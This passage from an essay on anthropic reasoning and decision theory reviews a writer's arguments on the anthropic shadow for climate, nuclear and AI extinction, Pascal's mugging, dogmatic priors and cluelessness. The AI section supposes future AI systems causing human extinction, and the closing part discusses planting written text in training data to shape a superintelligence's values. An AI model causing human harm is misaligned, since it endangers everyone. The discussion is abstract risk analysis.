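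Among real dangers, they worry most about runaway global warming. They cite a simulation in which a planet like Earth has a second fairly stable climate, averaging 57°C instead of today's 15°C. Some climate scientists take comfort from the Cretaceous period, about 100 million years ago, when Earth was much warmer and life flourished. Turchin objects that this ignores survival bias, since nobody would be here if the climate had tipped into the hotter state.

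The cancellation answers much of this. A milder reactor with a half-life of 10 billion years would give Earth about a 73% chance of surviving this long, compared with 1 in 35 trillion for the dangerous one. You would therefore need to have been almost certain of the dangerous reactor beforehand to believe in it now. For the same reason, the fact that the warm Cretaceous did not lead to a runaway greenhouse is evidence that similar conditions are safe.

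Turchin considers a version of this reply, which the paper attributes to SIA, and answers that it can only favour the safest kind of habitable planet. If all habitable planets are dangerous, we must have been lucky. That is true, but our survival is still evidence against the danger, so the reason for believing in it has to come from physics or geology.

The cancellation doesn't refute the point about human interference. A balloon that has sat undisturbed for an hour probably won't burst by itself in the next minute, but that is much weaker evidence about what one more breath would do. Humans may be warming the planet faster than it has ever warmed before, and Earth's survival is weak evidence about changes it has never undergone. Caution about unprecedented actions therefore makes sense even without an anthropic shadow, because we would be just as ignorant about a balloon whose bursting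 hurt nobody. A lucky escape also doesn't always leave damage behind; as one commenter observed, a tank that the enemy has missed in a dozen battles is no weaker in the next one.

### Nuclear extinction

Crisford's post discusses neither nuclear war nor AI, but his argument is easy to apply to the former. Suppose the chance of nuclear weapons causing human extinction has been either 0.1% or 3% in every year since 1945, and you initially find these equally probable. The chance of humanity surviving for about 80 years, as it has, is 92.3% (0.999⁸⁰) at the lower risk and 8.7% (0.97⁸⁰) at the higher one. The probability of the lower risk therefore rises from 50% to about 91%. If you think existence is never surprising, that probability stays at 50%.

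If the risk stays the same, the chance of extinction over the next 80 years is about 15% on Crisford's approach and 49% on the other.

The result depends on the initial probabilities. Someone who was initially 90% confident in the higher risk should now be only 54% confident in the lower one. Eighty years is also too short to distinguish between small risks. If the risk is either 0.1% or 0.01% a year, survival raises the probability of the smaller one only from 50% to 52%. Eighty years without extinction is therefore good evidence against a risk of several percent a year, but weak evidence that the risk is negligible.

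The calculation also covers only extinction. A nuclear war that left survivors would appear in their history books, so the shadow barely applies to it. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with using this point to argue against the shadow. Nuclear wars would rarely kill everyone, and the survivors would rebuild, so if such wars were very likely, most people might well live after one, but we do not.

A bigger problem is the assumption of constant risk. Crisford warns in a footnote that his argument covers only hazards whose underlying risk has, as far as we know, stayed roughly the same. This is plausible for asteroids but doubtful for nuclear weapons, because the arsenals, the countries that have them and the relations between those countries have all changed. Karlin, in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025), puts the total explosive power of the world's arsenals at 5% of its 1980s peak, but also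 cites a Pentagon estimate that China planned to more than double its stockpile by 2030.

Suppose someone thinks the risk was 0.1% a year until last year and has just jumped to 3%. On this view, humanity was almost exactly as likely to survive until now as it would be with a constant risk of 0.1%, so you can't use its survival to tell which view is right. You would have to look at what has changed.

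### AI

This limitation matters even more for AI, because most of the concern is about systems that don't exist yet. One hypothesis might be that future AI systems have a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and another that they have a 50% chance. If the two hypotheses agree about everything up to today, our survival so far is equally probable under both, so it shouldn't change their relative odds.

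Our track record provides very little evidence about the risk from AI, and this has nothing to do with the special position of observers. If the worry were that future AI would turn the sky green, today's blue sky would be equally uninformative. Rejecting the anthropic shadow therefore doesn't show that the risk from AI is low. It removes one reason for thinking that our track record makes us overconfident.

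Survival counts only slightly against the view that existing AI systems are already very dangerous. If you begin with even odds between no risk and a 5% annual risk of extinction, four years of survival raise the probability of no risk only to about 55%. Even this small update assumes the risk stays constant while the systems become much more capable.

If AI is treated as one more invention in a long series that humanity has survived, Crisford's argument would let you count the earlier survivals as evidence without discounting them for an anthropic shadow. But people who worry about AI usually think it differs from earlier inventions in the ways that matter, and the fact that humanity survived the printing press and the steam engine can't settle whether they are right.

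Karlin instead uses the shadow to predict the future. Karlin argues that if advanced AI is coming soon and is likely to kill us, most observers will be in histories where something delayed it, such as a war between the US and China over Taiwan. We should therefore take the possibility of such a catastrophe more seriously. But the supposed selection effect depends on surviving advanced AI, a danger we haven't yet faced, and we are just as likely to be alive today whether or not a war is coming. To avoid this problem, Karlin counts future memories and simulations of people like us as further cases in which we might find ourselves. That is a separate and much more speculative assumption, which Karlin does not defend, treating the idea "as if it is valid".

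## His other arguments on tiny probabilities, unknowable effects and AI values

How much humanity's survival should reassure you depends partly on the probabilities you started with. In February 2023, Crisford wrote on the EA Forum about recklessness, a problem where the answer depends almost entirely on those starting probabilities. He asked what was so wrong with the "dogmatic" solution, which is to begin with a prior that makes it very improbable that your actions have enormous effects.

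### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to have magical powers and promises to do an astronomical amount of good if you hand over your wallet. Suppose you choose by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Even if you think there is only one chance in a trillion that the stranger is honest, you should hand over the wallet if the promised good is worth more than a trillion times its contents. The EA Forum's topic page *Pascal's mugging* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) and Nick Bostrom (2009) for the thought experiment. Crisford thinks it is obvious that you may refuse.

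The problem remains even if you give up expected value. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023), the same Thomas who later wrote about the anthropic shadow, imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

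They prove that every way of ranking gambles must be at least one of the following:

- **reckless**: for any sure benefit, however good, and any chance, however tiny, there is a finite prize so large that the tiny chance of it is better
- **timid**: sometimes no increase in a prize, however vast, can make up for a slight drop in its probability
- **non-transitive**: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C

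The proof follows the devil's method, starting with a sure benefit. Unless your ranking is timid, you can always lower the probability slightly and more than make up for it with a larger prize. A finite number of these steps gets you down to any probability you like. If your ranking is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the sure benefit, so you are reckless.

Someone who maximizes expected value will be reckless if value has no ceiling, and timid if it has one, because near the ceiling the devil's next prize is hardly any better than the last. Crisford thinks that there can be no ceiling in ethics, since an act that helps twice as many people in the same way is twice as good. He therefore keeps expected value and looks for a solution in the probabilities.

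### A prior that penalises high stakes

Crisford proposes that, before looking at any evidence, you give a scenario less probability the more value your action would control in it, and zero probability if you could affect infinite value. This makes the mugger's promises in Pascal's mugging harder to believe as they grow.

He calls this a loophole because Beckstead and Thomas's result still holds. A dogmatic prior would not help you if God told you the exact probabilities, as in the devil's deals, but nobody knows the exact probability that a stranger is a sorcerer.

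Crisford accepts some arguments for acting on a tiny probability, such as one for voting. In a close election with N voters, your vote has about a 1/N chance of changing the result, and the result matters to about N people. With a million voters, you have a one-in-a-million chance of benefiting a million people, which is worth about as much as a sure benefit to one person. Crisford accepts this argument because it gives a good reason to believe in the small chance. He rejects arguments that assume an enormous effect is likely enough to matter just because we can't rule it out.

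He describes the penalty as proportional to the stakes, but arithmetic (not in his post) shows that this is slightly too weak. Suppose that for every whole number j from 1 upwards there is a scenario in which you could gain 2ʲ, and you give it probability 2⁻ʲ. Each scenario adds 2ʲ × 2⁻ʲ = 1 to the expected value, so infinitely many of them give an infinite total, which Crisford wants to avoid. If the probabilities are instead proportional to 4⁻ʲ, each must be 3 × 4⁻ʲ for them to add up to one, and the expected value is 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3. The penalty has to grow faster than the stakes, but not much faster, since probabilities proportional to 2⁻ʲ/j² also give a finite expected value.

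Even with an exactly proportional penalty, you may still have reason to hand over your wallet. The EA Forum page describes a version with roughly a 1 in 10ⁿ chance that someone has the power to affect 10ⁿ people. The mugger then gains nothing by raising the offer, because every offer has the same expected value. But if the offer is to save lives, that value could be as high as one life, and plenty of people would give up a wallet to save a life. If the chance is 1 in 10²ⁿ instead, an offer to save a million people is worth at most a millionth of a life, so you can refuse.

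### What is left of longtermism

Crisford believes that a dogmatic prior also avoids the strongest form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. The case for that view can rest on very small probabilities. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, cites Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread across the stars could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, an act that raises the probability of such a future by 10⁻³⁰ is worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation.

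But Tarsney also argues that work to prevent extinction resembles voting. In both cases the good outcome already has a middling probability, and your vote or donation can raise it very slightly. Tarsney shows that a general ban on giving up sure gains for such tiny shifts conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences should not run in a circle, that you should not choose what is worse however things turn out (a weak form of this rule is enough), and that any outcome could be better or worse. He suggests that people who dislike recklessness should leave some of these preferences unsettled.

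Crisford's prior avoids this conflict because it restricts your beliefs without adding limits on your preferences. He then needs evidence to distinguish the voter from the donor. We understand how votes decide elections, but the effect of a donation on the chance of extinction is often a guess. In a discussion about soil animals, Crisford said that estimates of humanity's chance of colonising the galaxy seem at least as robust as estimates of how much welfare a nematode can have. This is a weak endorsement, but it means he can't dismiss a vast future as just a mugger's story. His prior works against longtermist arguments of the "can't rule it out" kind, but much less against a well-supported estimate of what a particular project would achieve.

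### The analogy with Occam's razor

Crisford himself raises the obvious objection that this is motivated reasoning. You become extremely confident that certain claims are false because you dislike what would follow if they were true. He notes that we should normally form our beliefs and then decide what to do, whereas he starts from a problem about decisions and ends with a conclusion about beliefs.

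Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had tried to avoid this by basing the prior on life experience. If your actions have usually had modest effects, you might expect the effects of future ones to follow a bell curve around zero, which makes enormous effects extremely improbable. Crisford doubts that everyday decisions provide much evidence about whether a mugger comes from another dimension. He also worries that anyone who reasoned like this would be too sceptical of unprecedented events. He would rather adopt the assumption before seeing any evidence, and defend it in another way.

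His defence is that all learning depends on an assumption of the same kind. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. If you began by treating all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tosses as equally probable, you should still think the 100th toss is 50/50, because the two sequences that fit what you have seen are equally probable. To learn anything from the 99 heads, you must already have favoured sequences that follow simple rules, a preference known as Occam's razor. Justifying this preference by its past success would be circular, because it would assume that the past is a guide to the future.

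Crisford thinks the best defence of Occam's razor is practical. We need to learn, and we can learn only if the world follows fairly simple rules, so we should assume that it does. If we are wrong, we were doomed anyway. He defends dogmatic priors in a similar way, again arguing that if we are wrong, we were doomed anyway. We should maximise expected utility, which has no upper limit in ethics. If some of our options had infinite expected utility, we could not make sensible choices, so we should adopt priors that rule this out.

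One commenter pointed out that Occam's razor isn't the only useful rule. You could learn just as well if you favoured simple hypotheses everywhere except in one case, where you favoured a peculiar and complicated one. Crisford admitted he had no good reply. The same objection applies to the dogmatic prior, since many priors keep expected utility finite.

The analogy is weakest at its last step. If the world has no regularities, no method of learning works, so you lose nothing by assuming that it has some. But if you wrongly assume that you can't affect infinite value, you may lose a great deal, because someone who took the possibility seriously might have acted on it. Crisford takes for granted that such a person couldn't make sensible decisions. Pascal's original wager suggests that they could still decide, by choosing whichever act makes infinite value most probable, though that might be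 a mad way to live.

### Probabilities of exactly zero

Michael St Jules, who argued with Crisford at length in the comments, objected that no evidence can raise a probability of zero, because updating multiplies the prior by a likelihood and zero times anything is zero. Someone who gave an eternal afterlife a probability of zero, then woke up in what looked like the Heaven of the Bible and spent thousands of years there, would still have to be certain that it would end one day.

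Someone in the thread replied that you would more probably have gone insane. But St Jules had also given a case without anything supernatural. In it, scientists discover that all their evidence for an eventual end to the universe was mistaken, and our descendants spread beyond the edge of what we can now observe, further than any specific finite model gave them reason to expect. They would have no reason to doubt their sanity, but a dogmatist would still be sure that the value had a limit.

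Crisford found this version of the objection very persuasive. In the Heaven case, he would conclude that very powerful forces were at work and that he would be there for a long time, but he wasn't sure that even this would be convincing evidence that it would last literally for ever. He also replied that he need only give zero probability to his own power to affect infinite value, not to an infinite universe. This reply doesn't help much, because if our descendants might go on for ever, anyone who makes extinction less likely may be affecting infinite value.

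Crisford can't easily fall back on a very small probability either. In the discussion about soil animals, he imagined a sorcerer who claims to be able to create any number of beings at will. Because the claim doesn't specify a number, the prior can't penalise it for specifying a large one. Crisford argued that if you give the claim any fixed probability above zero, the sorcerer can always name a number large enough to persuade you to hand over your wallet.

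His main reply uses the statistician Leonard Savage's view of probability, in which calling A more probable than B means that you would rather receive a prize if A happens than if B happens. Crisford would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads 1,000 times in a row than on the mugger telling the truth. When he gives the mugger's claim a probability of zero, he is describing how he will act, and he can still regard the claim as possible. Possible events with probability zero are also ordinary in mathematics. If you pick a real number between 0 and 1 at random, the number you pick had probability zero of being chosen.

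St Jules suspected that this was circular, since we want probabilities to help us choose and Crisford was deriving them from his choices. Crisford answered that he would update on evidence like anyone else, and that he was only using his freedom to pick a prior, which Savage's axioms barely restrict. That deals with the circularity but doesn't show that his prior is a good one. When he judged beliefs about the two guns by the choices they led to, an outside observer could score those choices by counting the survivors. There is no similar way to score a refusal to consider infinite value.

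St Jules also argued that Savage's axioms do not permit unbounded utility, because they require you to rank every imaginable act, including acts of infinite expected value that you will never face. You would still have to rank those acts after changing your beliefs about muggers. Crisford could restrict the axioms to realistic options, as St Jules suggested, but the resulting theory would be weaker than the one he appealed to.

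St Jules preferred to let people ignore probabilities below some small threshold. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* supports a version of this and explains where it fails. Suppose an asteroid is about to destroy all life, and a billion people could each fire a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires, even though the missiles together would have about a 63% chance of stopping the asteroid.

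Rethink Priorities therefore distinguishes known chances, like those of the missiles, from vague guesses about how the world works, like the probability that a mugger is honest. Our evidence is often too coarse to tell one tiny guess from another, which can be a good reason to treat such guesses as zero when deciding. Crisford reaches the same verdicts in both cases, since he would act on tiny probabilities when they are objective. An advantage of rounding down is that your actual belief stays above zero, so St Jules's space colonists could change their minds, but you have to judge when evidence is too coarse to use.

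### The buried glass

With Pascal's mugging, you at least know whether the promised effect is good or bad, but often you don't know even that. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation may clearly do more good today than one to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, but either could alter the next thousand years in ways nobody can foresee. Philosophers call you clueless if you can't tell whether an act's total effects are good or bad in expectation.

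In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2025) try to recover the common-sense answer. They use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. You are clueless about a person if an act is better for that person under some probabilities in the range and worse under others. In "bottom-up" bracketing, you set aside everyone you are clueless about and decide by what is best for the rest. In "top-down" bracketing, you decide by what is best for the largest groups that you are not clueless about when each group is taken as a whole.

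The authors prefer the top-down rule because the bottom-up one can lead you to choose an option that is worse in total whatever happens. In their example, with names added here, option A gives Ann 1 unit of welfare and gives 10 to either Bob or Cat. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Cat would get nothing from A. An event of completely unknown probability determines which of them each option benefits. You are therefore clueless about which option is better for Bob and which is better for Cat, so under the bottom-up rule you consider only Ann and choose A. Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, accepts this result, arguing that reasons to help come from individual people and that neither Bob nor Cat has a reason to object to A. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, list the essay in joint second place in a forum contest on cluelessness that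 drew 76 entries.

In a comment on the essay, Crisford gave a counterexample. An act gives you a tasty snack now but leaves broken glass in the ground, which will very probably injure someone in about a century. The act also changes the chance of a dictatorship lasting thousands of years, but you are clueless about whether it raises or lowers that chance.

Suppose the snack is worth 1 to you and the injury is worth −100 to its victim, while the effect on the dictatorship could be worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000 to each person alive then. The victim's total is between −1,100 and +900, so you are clueless about the victim, as you are about everyone else in the future. Bracketing sets all of these people aside, which leaves only you, so it tells you to have the snack. Crisford could accept that the right choice is indeterminate, or that you should not have it. But bracketing's answer seems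 wrong, because the effects whose direction you know add up to 1 − 100 = −99.

He wasn't sure whether the top-down rule has the same problem, but with these numbers it does. The dictatorship would be bad for everyone in the future, so pooling those people increases the uncertainty, and any group you are not clueless about still contains only you.

Impartial Partially replied that if people a century from now are still cutting themselves on old glass, their society can't be so different from ours, and we should be no more clueless about the victim than about someone who steps on the glass tomorrow. Impartial Partially also argued that if we really were clueless, the victim would have no welfare-based reason to prefer that we remove the glass, and that injuring people without their consent is wrong whatever bracketing implies. Crisford was unconvinced by the point about the victim's preferences,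 because in the victim's place he would choose not to be cut, since that was the part of the effect he understood.

Another commenter wondered whether you might be clueless about your own lifetime welfare too, in which case bracketing would give no answer. Crisford answered by supposing that the far-future effect begins after your death. He also suggested that bracketing might have to apply to moments in a person's life, since it is not always clear what counts as one person over time. He had argued similarly about a pill that changes what you want, saying that the rule of treating others as they would like only makes sense for a person at a particular moment.

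Impartial Partially agreed that using moments might justify Crisford's intuition, but only if the dictatorship's effects fell outside the moment of the injury. Otherwise you would still be clueless about that moment. DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the bracketing paper, saw a wider problem. Many future moments will exist only if history goes a certain way, so an act will clearly harm some of them and clearly benefit others, and the rule may again give no answer.

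Another objection was that Crisford had unfairly set up his example to favour his conclusion by grouping all the unknown effects together. If you group the effects differently, you may end up ignoring different ones. Crisford called this a fair challenge and agreed that "ignore whatever you are clueless about" is no general solution. He would group effects by how imprecise their probabilities are, which seemed to him more relevant than who experiences them. He has not turned this into a rule, but even without one, his example shows that bracketing can conflict with the intuition that made it attractive.

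### Training an AI's values

Crisford has no developed theory about shaping an AI's values, but he raised doubts in a forum comment. He was responding to a proposal to add specially written text to language models' training data so that a future superintelligent system would share its views, such as kindness towards animals. He could imagine that removing a concept from the data completely, or introducing a new one, would have an effect. But if the data already contained plenty of every kind of view, he found it hard to see how a little more text would predictably change such a system's values, especially as the system would also have hidden reasoning and stored memories. He said he didn't know much about AI alignment and asked to read more. His doubt is an intuition about an empirical question, and hidden reasoning doesn't settle it, because training could influence that reasoning too. He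 still thought the text might be worth adding for the sake of the ordinary language models that people use every day.
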